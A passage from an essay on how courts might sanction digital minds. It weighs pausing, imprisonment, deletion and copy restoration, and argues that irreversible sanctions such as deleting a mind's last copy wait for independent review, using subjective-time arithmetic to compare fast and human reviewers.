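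Imprisonment is also hard to undo. The court could restore a copy of the seller from before its sentence, and the copy would not remember prison, but someone would still have lived through those years. Pausing the seller does less damage. A paused mind presumably experiences nothing and can resume where it stopped, although its customers and friends will have carried on without it.

If the court deletes the seller, it can restore the seller only as it was when last saved. If no copy survives, the deletion is permanent. Publishing a mind's secrets or letting copies of it escape is usually permanent too.

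A fast court should not delete a mind's last copy, forcibly change its values or memories, publish its private data, or make it serve a sentence of several subjective years until a slower, independent review has confirmed the order. During the review, the court could pause the mind and protect a saved copy. In a related proposal, Bostrom and Shulman suggest that society could preserve copies of early AIs whose freedom people restrict for safety, and compensate them once the danger has passed.

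Any such delay is open to serious objections. If a human review takes ten days, the paused mind misses 27 subjective years of the life around it, which is a heavy punishment if it is innocent. Any victims wait just as long for the case to end, and a penalty that comes decades later may deter fewer offenders. Slower reviewers are also not always better, as Michigan's investigators showed.

But these are mostly objections to waiting for humans. A separate panel of fast judges could complete a subjective month of review in 43 minutes of real time, and that would probably be enough for most of these sanctions. Before a deletion, it seems worth waiting even for a human, because keeping a guilty mind paused for ten more days requires little more than storage, and no later ruling can help an innocent one after the court has destroyed its last copy.
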